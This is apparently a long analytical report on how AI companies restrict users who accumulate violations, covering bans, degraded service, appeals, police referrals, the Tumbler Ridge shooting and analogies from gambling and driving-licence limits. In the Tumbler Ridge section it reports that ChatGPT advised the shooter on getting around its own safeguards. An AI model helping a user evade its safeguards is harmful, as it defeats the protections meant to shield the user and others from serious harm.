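Li and colleagues summarise two studies that did ask users. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people often considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained the refusal or redirected them. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people viewed unexplained refusals more negatively than answers that gave safe general information but left out the dangerous details. Both results favour degraded service over flat refusal, but they concern refusals of single requests. Someone refused everything, including help with a recipe, has more reason to be frustrated,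 and an explanation may help less.

Across the 16 models, 39% of refusals gave the user a safer alternative straight away, such as information or a crisis line, and 55% offered to help with something else. A fixed notice that an account has reached its limit would include neither unless its designers added them. It would also be the same for everyone, so a suicidal user would lose the extra care that models now show in self-harm cases.

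## What AI companies do now when violations accumulate

OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict users who keep breaking their rules. Most of their published rules for restricting users are based on recent behaviour, and OpenAI has different ones for different kinds of harm.

### Warnings, suspensions and permanent bans

When OpenAI's automated tools find a problematic message in ChatGPT, OpenAI usually issues a warning or blocks the reply, and it reserves bans for "egregious behavior". In November 2026, OpenAI described three measures against accounts. A warning leaves the account open and may set a deadline for fixing the problem. A suspension limits access temporarily. OpenAI may close the account permanently if the problem continues after a warning or the deadline passes.

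Users do not always go through these steps in order. OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to help commit violence, and it aims to revoke access immediately once it finds that someone has committed an offence that warrants a ban.

OpenAI announced a rule on October 30, 2026 that comes closer to a running count. ChatGPT can now end a chat that shows signs of someone fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). In effect, each ended chat counts equally, however serious it was. A user's account could also be paused without the user having broken a rule, because fixating on violence is not the same as planning it.

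On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduced a separate process for handling requests for child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT stops the conversation, shows a warning and hides the chat from the user's history, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI may also suspend the account. Repeated violations can bring longer suspensions or, after a separate review, permanent closure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) gives the length of the initial suspension as 24 hours, but Business Today notes that OpenAI has not specified a standard period. A suspended person may not need a second account to continue using ChatGPT, because the suspension applies to the account and people can also use ChatGPT without signing in.

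Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own products face separate limits. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, currently mainly to catch suspicious work in biology and chemistry. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning by e-mail. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, by contrast, an organisation that passes the thresholds for suspicious hacking activity loses access for only seven days and can ask support to restore it sooner.

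One customer's requests may therefore cut off everyone who uses the same product. To prevent this, OpenAI asks developers to label each request with a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole organisation.

In OpenAI's published rules, the closest thing to permanent refusal is a block on a user's identifier. After a high-confidence violation, every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails, and OpenAI cannot currently unblock it. If a developer found that the block was a mistake, they could apparently help the person only by issuing a new identifier. But OpenAI also tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because the block works only if the person keeps the same identifier.

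When OpenAI bans a user from its own services, it may also ban their other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. This applies the ban to the person and not just to one account, but OpenAI does not explain how it recognises the person or how often it succeeds.

Anthropic bans users for repeatedly violating its Usage Policy. It also bans accounts created from countries it does not serve and accounts that break its terms in other ways, so a banned Claude user may never have asked for anything harmful.

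### Slower, weaker or more cautious service

OpenAI has moved users whose activity looked suspicious to a model less capable at hacking. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, automated monitors looked for signs of hacking and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the monitors could flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Affected users could see which model had answered, and they could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access programme. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

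OpenAI still used account-level checks in June 2026. If an account had recently sent many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI could run extra checks on every request that account sent to two GPT-5.6 models, including requests on unrelated subjects. Someone who had asked many risky security questions could therefore wait longer for help with a cover letter. Users who didn't want to wait could retry with a faster but less capable model.

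The extra checks ended once the user's recent activity no longer met the criteria and a temporary period had passed, but new risky requests could extend that period. Unlike a lifetime budget, which only shrinks, this kind of record fades with time. People whose jobs regularly involve such requests could still have faced the checks for months, because their ordinary work would have kept extending the period. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer described any account-level checks, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had ended the checks or only removed the description.

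The October announcement included a milder restriction. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The user can presumably still get help with homework or a recipe. This is the closest of these measures to degraded service that withholds only risky help. It depends on warning signs that OpenAI has not defined and says it is still learning to recognise reliably.

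Claude can also end conversations, but ended chats do not lead to a pause in the user's access. Anthropic introduced the feature in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 mainly to protect the model, in case AI systems have welfare. In tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and tended to end abusive conversations when it could. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user, or if the user asks it to. The user can then start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

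Anthropic and OpenAI could treat the same person in opposite ways. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, but OpenAI lets ChatGPT end a chat if a user seems fixated on harming another person. Ending the chat stops the assistant from reinforcing the fixation, but the assistant can then no longer try to calm the person down or suggest other help.

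### Appeals and what banned users keep

OpenAI lets users appeal a warning, suspension or closure through a link in the email that announces it. It asks people appealing a warning or closure to include any dates when someone else may have used the account and the steps they have taken to secure it. This lets the owner of a stolen account explain what happened. Appealing a suspension for requesting child abuse material does not restore access while the appeal is pending, so a short suspension may end before OpenAI decides the appeal.

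Banned Claude users must log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask Anthropic to review it.

Both companies invite appeals from people who think a decision was wrong, but neither describes a way for someone to admit a violation and ask for another chance. Their reviews can therefore correct false charges but, unlike the French licence system, do not restore a budget that someone really used up. Temporary suspensions restore access to people who broke the rules, but only because time has passed. Trusted Access requires a check before it restores the stronger model, though mostly of the user's identity rather than their past conduct.

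Users banned by Anthropic can still log in to delete their account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Exporting reduces the harm of being locked out for someone who kept notes on an illness or drafts of a book in Claude, because they can take the material to another assistant, but it doesn't help someone who needs new help and can't get it elsewhere.

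If deleting an account also erased the record of past harm, a user could return with a full lifetime budget. To prevent that, the company would have to keep some information about people who had asked it to delete their data.

### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Anthropic's figures start in the second half of 2024, when it banned 1.1 million accounts. The percentages in this table are calculated from the company's rounded numbers.

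| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. The overturn rate more than tripled. This could be due to more mistakes, more generous reviewers, or a single faulty filter that affected many innocent users at once.

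The 10.6% overturn rate covers only the few bans that users appealed, so it doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong. Reversals came to 0.37% of all bans, which would be the error rate if reviewers decided every appeal correctly and every unappealed ban was right. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the error rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts in six months.

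Either assumption could be quite wrong. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 10.6%. But some innocent users may give up, open another account or switch to a competitor, and reviewers may wrongly reject some appeals. An appeal can also concern a ban from an earlier period.

Anthropic does not say how many of the bans involve fraudulent or automated accounts. If, to take an invented number, 9 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were automated and nobody appealed for them, the 42,000 reversals would be 1.75% of the remaining bans, rather than 0.37% of all bans. Such accounts cannot explain the whole increase, though, because the number of appeals would then have stayed near 52,000.

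Anthropic also bans users for different reasons. In its reports up to the first half of 2025, it mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. Since the report for the second half of 2025, it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions, so its counts may cover more kinds of bans than before. If Anthropic reverses a ban because the user was in a supported country after all, the reversal is not evidence of how well it judges harm.

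The most useful number for a lifetime budget would be how many banned users had reached a limit gradually, but Anthropic's totals do not separate them from people it banned for one serious act. The totals also do not show how many banned users had received a warning, how long they had used Claude, how many came back under another name, or how losing Claude affected them. Because the totals count accounts, one fraudster with fifty accounts adds as much as fifty people who each lost their only account.

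OpenAI did not say in its October announcement how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had paused or banned. The company's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include what OpenAI calls relevant data.

### Reviewers, police, parents and trusted contacts

At OpenAI, a case of possible violence usually starts with an automated flag. Trained reviewers then read the conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for deeper investigation. They treat the user's history as evidence to interpret, not as a total that triggers a response by itself.

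When OpenAI bans a user for violence, it usually tells no one else. Before it refers a case to the police, investigators assess the risk with structured criteria. OpenAI can refer a case even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, OpenAI promised to strengthen its safety protocols after reports that it had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's account without telling the authorities.

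OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. The number therefore does not show whether referrals are rising, how many prevented violence or how many sent the police to someone harmless.

Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. It made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Most came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with known abuse images. Another 193 concerned other dangers, such as grooming or an imminent risk to a child. A single file can be enough for a report, so reporting does not depend on how many violations a user has accumulated.

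Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert when ChatGPT's systems and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. The alert contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe, and they cannot read the conversations. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told these parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, which lets them step in when the teenager loses access. It is working on similar alerts for temporary pauses.

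In tests of the teen version of ChatGPT, alerts about distress often reached parents late or not at all. The non-profit Common Sense Media ran the tests using conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and its October 2026 report is cited in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. If an assistant locked out a distressed teenager and relied on such an alert, the teenager could be left without help from either the assistant or a parent.

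OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* announced on May 7, 2026 that adults can name a trusted contact. By August, the feature was available in most countries to adults with personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. The user picks one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect talk of suicide that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then aim to review the conversation within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that says suicide came up and suggests checking in, without details of the chat.

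The feature brings in another person without taking the assistant away, so it avoids lock-out harm. But it works only for people who chose a contact in advance, and that contact may be asleep or out of reach when the message arrives. It also covers only suicide, so a user whose delusions worsened over months of conversation would not trigger it, even though a budget for harm to the user might have run out long before.

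### Thresholds that users cannot see

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the contracts, as in force on November 6, 2025, that consumers must accept to use ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. Two people independently answered a list of questions about each service, and a third with experience of legal terms helped settle their disagreements.

All six contracts allow the company to suspend or terminate the service if a user violates the terms. None gives clear criteria for how serious a violation must be, or for which violations lead to suspension rather than termination. Claude's terms also allow Anthropic to degrade the service, but don't define this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provide for human involvement in decisions to suspend or terminate.

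The study covered only documents that are part of the contract, so it left out many of the help pages that describe warnings and appeals. Those pages give more detail but still rarely state how many violations lead to a ban or how long each one counts.

The contracts also hold users solely responsible for both what they type and what the assistant writes. Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot see or control how the model produces its answers, and that a bad answer may come from the model as much as from the request. A harm budget that followed these contracts could count the assistant's mistakes against the user.

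Hidden thresholds weaken deterrence as well, because a ChatGPT user cannot tell whether the next ended chat will bring a pause. OpenAI has a reason to keep the threshold secret, since someone who knew that the fourth ended chat led to a pause could stop at three. Warning users whenever a violation counts against them would avoid most of this problem, because honest users could change their behaviour without learning exactly where the limit is.

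## Case reports of an evaded ban, mistaken suspensions and lost access

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user, who then kept using it through a second account and killed eight people the following February. In June 2026, the company suspended other users by mistake. These cases give some evidence of what happens after a company cuts someone off, which experiments with scripted users cannot provide, although neither decision came from a harm budget.

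### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and a brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

In a February 26 letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had violated the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". It had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", according to a company statement in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned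 in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

Fortune (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), lawsuits against the company allege that its safety team recommended a referral and that its leaders vetoed it. OpenAI denies that the executive named in the suits as the decision-maker took part in the original decision. No court has ruled on these claims.

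OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed Van Rootselaar. The company found her second account only after the police had made her name public, according to the Associated Press report on WTOP. British Columbia later sued OpenAI. According to the province's complaint, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the company held a name, an e-mail address, network addresses and a rough location for both accounts. If the names matched, a simple search might have linked the accounts months earlier. But blocking everyone who shares a banned person's name would lock out innocent people, so a match would need a further check.

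OpenAI had also loosened its criteria for referrals since the ban. O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She wrote that the work with outside experts on these criteria took place "several months ago", probably before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to people it had already banned. A company can review old bans this way only if it keeps the reasons for each decision, which a harm budget that stored only a balance of zero would not do.

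After the shooting, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of banned users who return, prioritizing the most dangerous, and to periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the news that the new criteria would have led to a referral "cold comfort" for the families.

In April, the local newspaper Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published a letter from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologising for not alerting the police. Families began suing in California the same month, partly because, their lawyers say, Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering (CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026)). Witnesses filed 30 more lawsuits in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for these, saying it had walked away from mediation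 (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province sued on September 21, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product, and asserting that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

Much of the evidence is only now becoming public. On December 3, a US judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs with narrow redactions, over OpenAI's objections (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The magazine *Mother Jones* had already reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating ChatGPT's use of personal data, including whether its replies could influence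 behaviour. OpenAI has gone to court to contest the commissioner's order for documents (Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026)).

### What each response could have changed

OpenAI tried permanent refusal by banning Van Rootselaar, but she got around the ban with a second account. Better detection might have kept her off ChatGPT, but she could have gone to a competitor. The gaming platform Roblox had also banned her, and neither ban stopped her from posting about mass shooters elsewhere. Banning someone from a chatbot also doesn't remove their access to guns. Nobody knows whether she would have carried out the attack without ChatGPT.

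Degraded service might have kept her in one account, where reviewers could see her whole history, if that account still gave her what she wanted. The judge described her as someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". If she wanted support with those issues, an account that still offered it might have been enough. But the judge also allowed redactions of conversations that contained tactical advice about weapons. If she wanted that kind of help, she would have had little reason to stay in a restricted account.

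A reset after six months would have restored her access before the shooting, which is an argument against automatic refills after a serious violation. A review in December 2025 could still have helped, because the reviewer might have applied the looser criteria and called the police. But she had no reason to request one while her second account worked, so a company would have to schedule reviews of its most serious cases instead of waiting for appeals.

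Unlike the other responses, escalation to the police would not have depended on which account she used. Once officers knew her name, a new e-mail address would not have hidden her. But the police already knew of her through earlier mental health contacts, and it is unclear what they would have done with a report about conversations eight months before the attack. The province's assertion about one telephone call is plausible, but nobody can check it.

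Van Rootselaar's family might also have been able to step in. She told ChatGPT she was a minor, so an alert to parents like the one OpenAI introduced in July 2026 might have reached them when OpenAI banned her, if they had used linked accounts. Such an alert is less intrusive than a police visit, but it relies on relatives who may not know what to do and may themselves be in danger.

### The cost of needless police visits

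OpenAI told CityNews that it is cautious about referrals because over-enforcement can distress people, for example when the police arrive at their home unannounced, and raises privacy concerns. Lawyers for the families instead allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands" (Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*).

The number of needless visits could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 people a year over violent conversations and that 10 of them would go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 4 of the 10 to the police and 1% of the others, which means about 100 needless referrals. Under a looser rule, it refers 8 of the 10 and 10% of the others, which means about 1,000. The looser rule leads to 4 more attackers being referred but also about 900 more needless referrals,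 or about 225 for each additional attacker. If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, there are about 450 needless referrals for each additional attack prevented.

Preventing an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge may well justify 450 upsetting visits. The visits are harder to justify if some end in violence or if fear of a visit stops people from talking about their problems. There is a little evidence of such fear. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit user who had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot as if it were a therapist. The user had done nothing illegal and had deleted the account, but was still "terrified" of being flagged to the police. A single post can't show how common this fear is.

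A company can reduce needless police visits and still share some doubtful cases with others. It could ask a crisis service to make contact first, or give the police enough context to choose a telephone call over a visit. If a case is too weak to refer to the police, the company could still message a parent or a contact the user had chosen.

### Canada's proposed rules

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, on June 10, 2026. The bill would require operators of AI chatbots to take emergency measures in crisis situations. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains in *Bill C-34* (2026) that these include directing users to human support when they express thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming others. If a user had just made a threat, a bare notice that their budget had run out would probably not satisfy this duty.

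The bill would not require companies to report violent conversations to the police, although British Columbia had asked for that. The province's attorney general says the federal government plans guidelines instead (Winnipeg Free Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). A new commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. Companies would also have to describe any procedure they have for alerting the police to serious risks and publish how often they use it. These figures would help show how cautious a company is, but not whether its referrals prevented any harm.

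The bill is not yet law. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on November 19 (CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026)).

### The mistaken suspensions of June 5, 2026

Four months after the shooting, OpenAI made the opposite error and suspended some accounts incorrectly. At 1:26 p.m. on June 5, it posted on its status page that some users might have trouble getting into their accounts. Just under two hours later, it explained that an issue had caused the suspensions. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of these messages on a monitoring service, lists the incident's length as 2 hours and 42 minutes.

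That figure is too low because it stops at 4:09 p.m., when OpenAI first marked the incident as resolved. At 9:19 p.m., the company was still finding more affected users and sorting out their subscriptions and credits. It closed the incident at 6:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after the first message. In its messages, OpenAI did not say how many people had lost access or what had caused the fault.

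Most affected users apparently did not have to prove their innocence, because OpenAI found the fault and restored their accounts itself. This is much better than leaving each person to appeal. It was possible because many accounts failed at once, which made the mistake easy to notice.

With a lifetime budget, the same kind of fault could stay hidden. Suppose the budget is 1 and a broken filter wrongly deducts 0.3 from every user in one afternoon. Only people with 0.3 or less remaining would lose access and complain. Everyone else would notice nothing and run out early, perhaps years later, when nobody remembered the fault. To correct the error, the company would need a record of which version of which filter made each deduction. It could then reverse all the broken version's deductions at once, including those from users who had not noticed.

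Some people claimed that the repair had not restored their accounts. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user rvarella wrote that OpenAI had banned them by e-mail on June 5 and rejected their appeal with an automated message. The user had "years of work" in the account, denied any violation and did not understand the accusation. A support representative confirmed that OpenAI had wrongly deactivated some accounts and suggested another appeal, but the user said the system did not allow one. The representative later wrote that the responsible team had reviewed the account and upheld the decision, and directed the user to OpenAI's Privacy Portal for a copy of the data.

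Nobody outside OpenAI can verify this account. The ban may have been a mistake that the repair missed, or it may have been justified and just happened to fall on the same day. OpenAI declined to give more information about its decision, so the user could not rebut it and readers of the thread could not judge it. The user also complained of not having the thousands of followers that had helped others "make noise". If publicity does speed up corrections, wrongly banned users without an audience will wait longer.

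### Evidence on lock-out harm

Few studies cover people who lost access to an assistant, and none of the evidence here comes from following banned users over time. Rowe and colleagues come closest to a broad survey of complaints. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harms from AI. The model then built a list of 47 specific kinds of harm from the posts, without using an existing list. One is wrongful account bans and loss of access, and another is the lack of human recourse, appeal and customer support.

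These categories show that people complain about lock-outs often enough for the subject to stand out in a very large collection, but not how many bans were wrongful, since each post gives only the poster's account. The collection probably leaves out many relevant posts, because the researchers told the model to exclude generic complaints about account access. In a check of 100 posts, 30% of those the model had labelled as AI harms were not AI harms. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general public.

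What people lose falls into several kinds, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

**Lost work.** A user in the support thread says that losing access interrupted their work, and the payments company that lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once is a similar case. OpenAI confirmed in its messages that the June suspensions affected subscriptions and credits. This is good evidence that lock-outs interrupt work and can cost money, but there is no estimate of how much is lost. The time needed to switch can range from minutes for someone who uses an assistant to polish e-mails to weeks for a company that has built its product on one model.

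**Lost data.** Rvarella asked repeatedly for a copy of the data, apparently more urgently than for the account itself. A company can prevent much of this harm by letting banned users export their files, as Anthropic generally does. It could also warn people before the budget runs out. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises similar advice from software researchers, who say companies should give notice before withdrawing an interface that other programs depend on, and should name alternatives. A harm budget makes early warning easy, because the balance usually falls gradually. But a warning would also give a fraudster time to prepare a new account.

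**Lost attachment.** The best evidence on lost attachment comes from OpenAI's withdrawal of a model rather than from user bans. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It brought GPT-4o back after users protested, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Users wanted to keep GPT-4o partly because of how it interacted with them and the relationship they had formed with it. They also doubted that the new models were adequate replacements.

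These users still had their accounts and a newer model, so their complaints concern only the loss of a particular model. A permanent refusal would take away more. But a banned user can sometimes find the same model elsewhere, which may be impossible once a model is retired. The people who used the hashtag also cared enough to campaign, so their posts don't show how many other users hardly noticed the change.

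Other studies support the idea that such losses can hurt. Wu cites Banks (2024), who studied the closure of the companion app Soulmate AI and found that some users saw it as the disappearance of a product, while others experienced it as the death of a person. Rowe and colleagues found that Reddit posts about grief over discontinued AI companions came in bursts, and that an established expert list of AI risks did not include this kind of grief.

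In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, and this became part of the GPT-4o dispute. Moving a user whose budget has run out to a more cautious model could therefore cause some of the same distress as locking them out, particularly if the switch came without explanation during a difficult conversation.

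**Lost support in a crisis.** There is evidence that people use chatbots for emotional support, such as the Reddit user who treated one as a therapist. None of these studies shows what happens when a company cuts off someone who relies on a chatbot this way. The person may lose the only place where they talk about suicidal thoughts, or they may escape a chatbot that was making things worse. British Columbia alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent ideas, which would make continued access dangerous. The possible harm from a lock-out is serious enough to justify including a referral to human help every time, even without proof of how often that harm occurs.

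A banned user might turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, or to a model that runs on their own computer and that no company monitors. The worry is reasonable, but the cases and studies here contain no evidence of it. Van Rootselaar returned to the same service. OpenAI did not connect her new account with her earlier record, so the account shared one disadvantage of a less safe tool.

None of this evidence provides a figure for lock-out harm that could replace the invented 3 units in the earlier comparison of the four responses. OpenAI could better estimate this harm by studying the people it mistakenly suspended in June. Banned users differ from others in many ways, but if the fault affected accounts regardless of what their owners had done, any later difference between the suspended users and similar users who kept their access would be due to the suspension. The study would still understate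 the harm of permanent refusal, because most of the suspended users apparently got their accounts back within a day.

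## Records from gambling, driving and online platforms

Gambling regulators, licensing authorities and online platforms have long set limits on individuals, and researchers have followed some of the people who reached them. Most of the limits cover a month or a few years, and only the radiation limit for astronauts covers a whole career.

| System | Limit | What happens at the limit | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
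| Norsk Tipping, Norway | Losses of 20,000 kroner a month | The player cannot lose any more | A new month |
| Online gambling, Germany | Deposits of €1,000 a month across all licensed operators | The player cannot deposit any more | A new month, or a higher limit on application |
| Self-exclusion, Sweden | None, because gamblers exclude themselves | Licensed operators turn the gambler away | The end of the chosen period |
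| Driving licence, Quebec | 15 points within two years (12 before 1990) | The driver loses the licence | A waiting period and a new exam |
| Wikipedia | Moderators decide case by case | The editor cannot edit, often for about a day | Expiry or a successful appeal |
| Xbox | 8 strikes, each kept for six months | The player loses social features for a year | The end of that year |
| Spaceflight, NASA | 600 millisieverts over a career | The astronaut cannot fly a mission that would exceed the limit | None |

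### Compulsory gambling limits

Norsk Tipping, the larger of Norway's two gambling monopolies, can enforce its limit because it knows who is playing. Customers register with a bank identity check, and the company records their gambling by game and date, except for paper scratch cards. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) analysed these records for a random 2% of its customers in 2019, almost 40,000 people. Among those who lost money over the year, half lost less than 1,778 kroner and 99% lost less than 41,732, an average of under 3,500 a month. The largest loss was 240,612 kroner, almost exactly twelve times the monthly limit. The limit therefore did not affect nearly all customers, although yearly totals can hide a single month of heavy losses.

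Some games have much lower limits of their own. On Multix, a set of casino-style games on machines in kiosks and pubs, a player could lose at most 2,700 kroner a month. The largest yearly loss on Multix was 32,400 kroner, twelve times the monthly limit, and one player in a hundred lost at least 31,917. The top 1% of Multix players accounted for only 5.8% of its losses, compared with 38.3% for Keno, a daily lottery without its own limit. The games differ in other ways, but the low limit probably explains much of the gap. An assistant with a separate budget for one risky function could likewise limit the heaviest users of that function without restricting their other uses.

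*Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) summarises an earlier survey of 2,352 online customers of Norsk Tipping, taken soon after the Norwegian limit was introduced. Four-fifths viewed the limit positively, and very few said they gambled with other operators after reaching their spending limits. But the survey relied on self-reports, and it covered only Norsk Tipping's customers, so it may have missed heavy gamblers who had already moved to foreign sites.

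Norway also offers some evidence for warning people early. In another study that Auer and Griffiths describe, players who received personal feedback when they had used 80% of their monthly loss limit then gambled significantly less money than similar players who received none.

A national limit is harder to enforce in Germany, where many companies compete. A central register called the limit file tracks each player's limit across all of them. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 European countries and found no other system of this kind.

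German players can apply for a higher deposit limit, with stricter conditions for larger amounts. To deposit up to €10,000 a month, a player must prove their financial standing every year and accept a loss limit of at most 20% of the new deposit limit, and the operator must watch for signs of problem gambling. Above €10,000, the player must be at least 21, the operator must report risky or addictive behaviour to the regulator immediately, and no more than 1% of an operator's active customers may have such a limit. Nobody may deposit more than €30,000. An AI company could similarly grant a larger harm budget to a nurse who needs one, in return for closer monitoring.

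The German evidence on evasion is hard to interpret. In February 2022, a slots website surveyed 1,000 of its customers, and Auer and Griffiths compared the answers with account records. Only 76 customers had ever deposited the full €1,000 in a month, but 605 said they had reached the maximum. Deposits on other sites may explain part of the gap, and some customers may have meant a lower limit they had set themselves.

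Of those 605 people, 253 said they had continued to gamble. Forty-eight had used sites that ignored the German rules. Fifty-one had used sites that followed the rules, which a working central register should have prevented. Germany had not yet issued any licences for online slots or casino games, so the register may not have covered these sites. In 2025, Marionneau and colleagues were still calling for an evaluation of the German system.

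Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, warn that strict limits could send the heaviest gamblers to unlicensed sites. Surveys of a licensed company's customers are a poor way to test this, because the people who have left are the hardest to reach.

### Limits and exclusions that gamblers choose

Results for people who choose a limit may not apply to people who have one forced on them. Auer and Griffiths describe a study of 49,560 customers of the gambling company Kindred, in which those who set a spending limit spent less a year later than those who did not. They may have spent less because they already wanted to cut down. In a randomised trial with the Finnish operator PAF, prompting new customers to set a deposit limit led more of them to set one but did not reduce their losses. The trial tested the prompt, so a limit may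 still help people who want one.

In a Canadian study cited by Marionneau and colleagues, gamblers who set a binding limit reduced their spending more than gamblers who set one they could exceed. Many European countries let players lower their limit immediately but make them wait between 24 hours and seven days to raise it.

Since January 2019, Sweden has let any adult use an official online identity to join Spelpaus, a national register that excludes them from all licensed gambling for one, three, six or twelve months. Licensed operators must check the register whenever someone logs in. Nobody can cancel early, and the twelve-month exclusion continues after that period until the person ends it.

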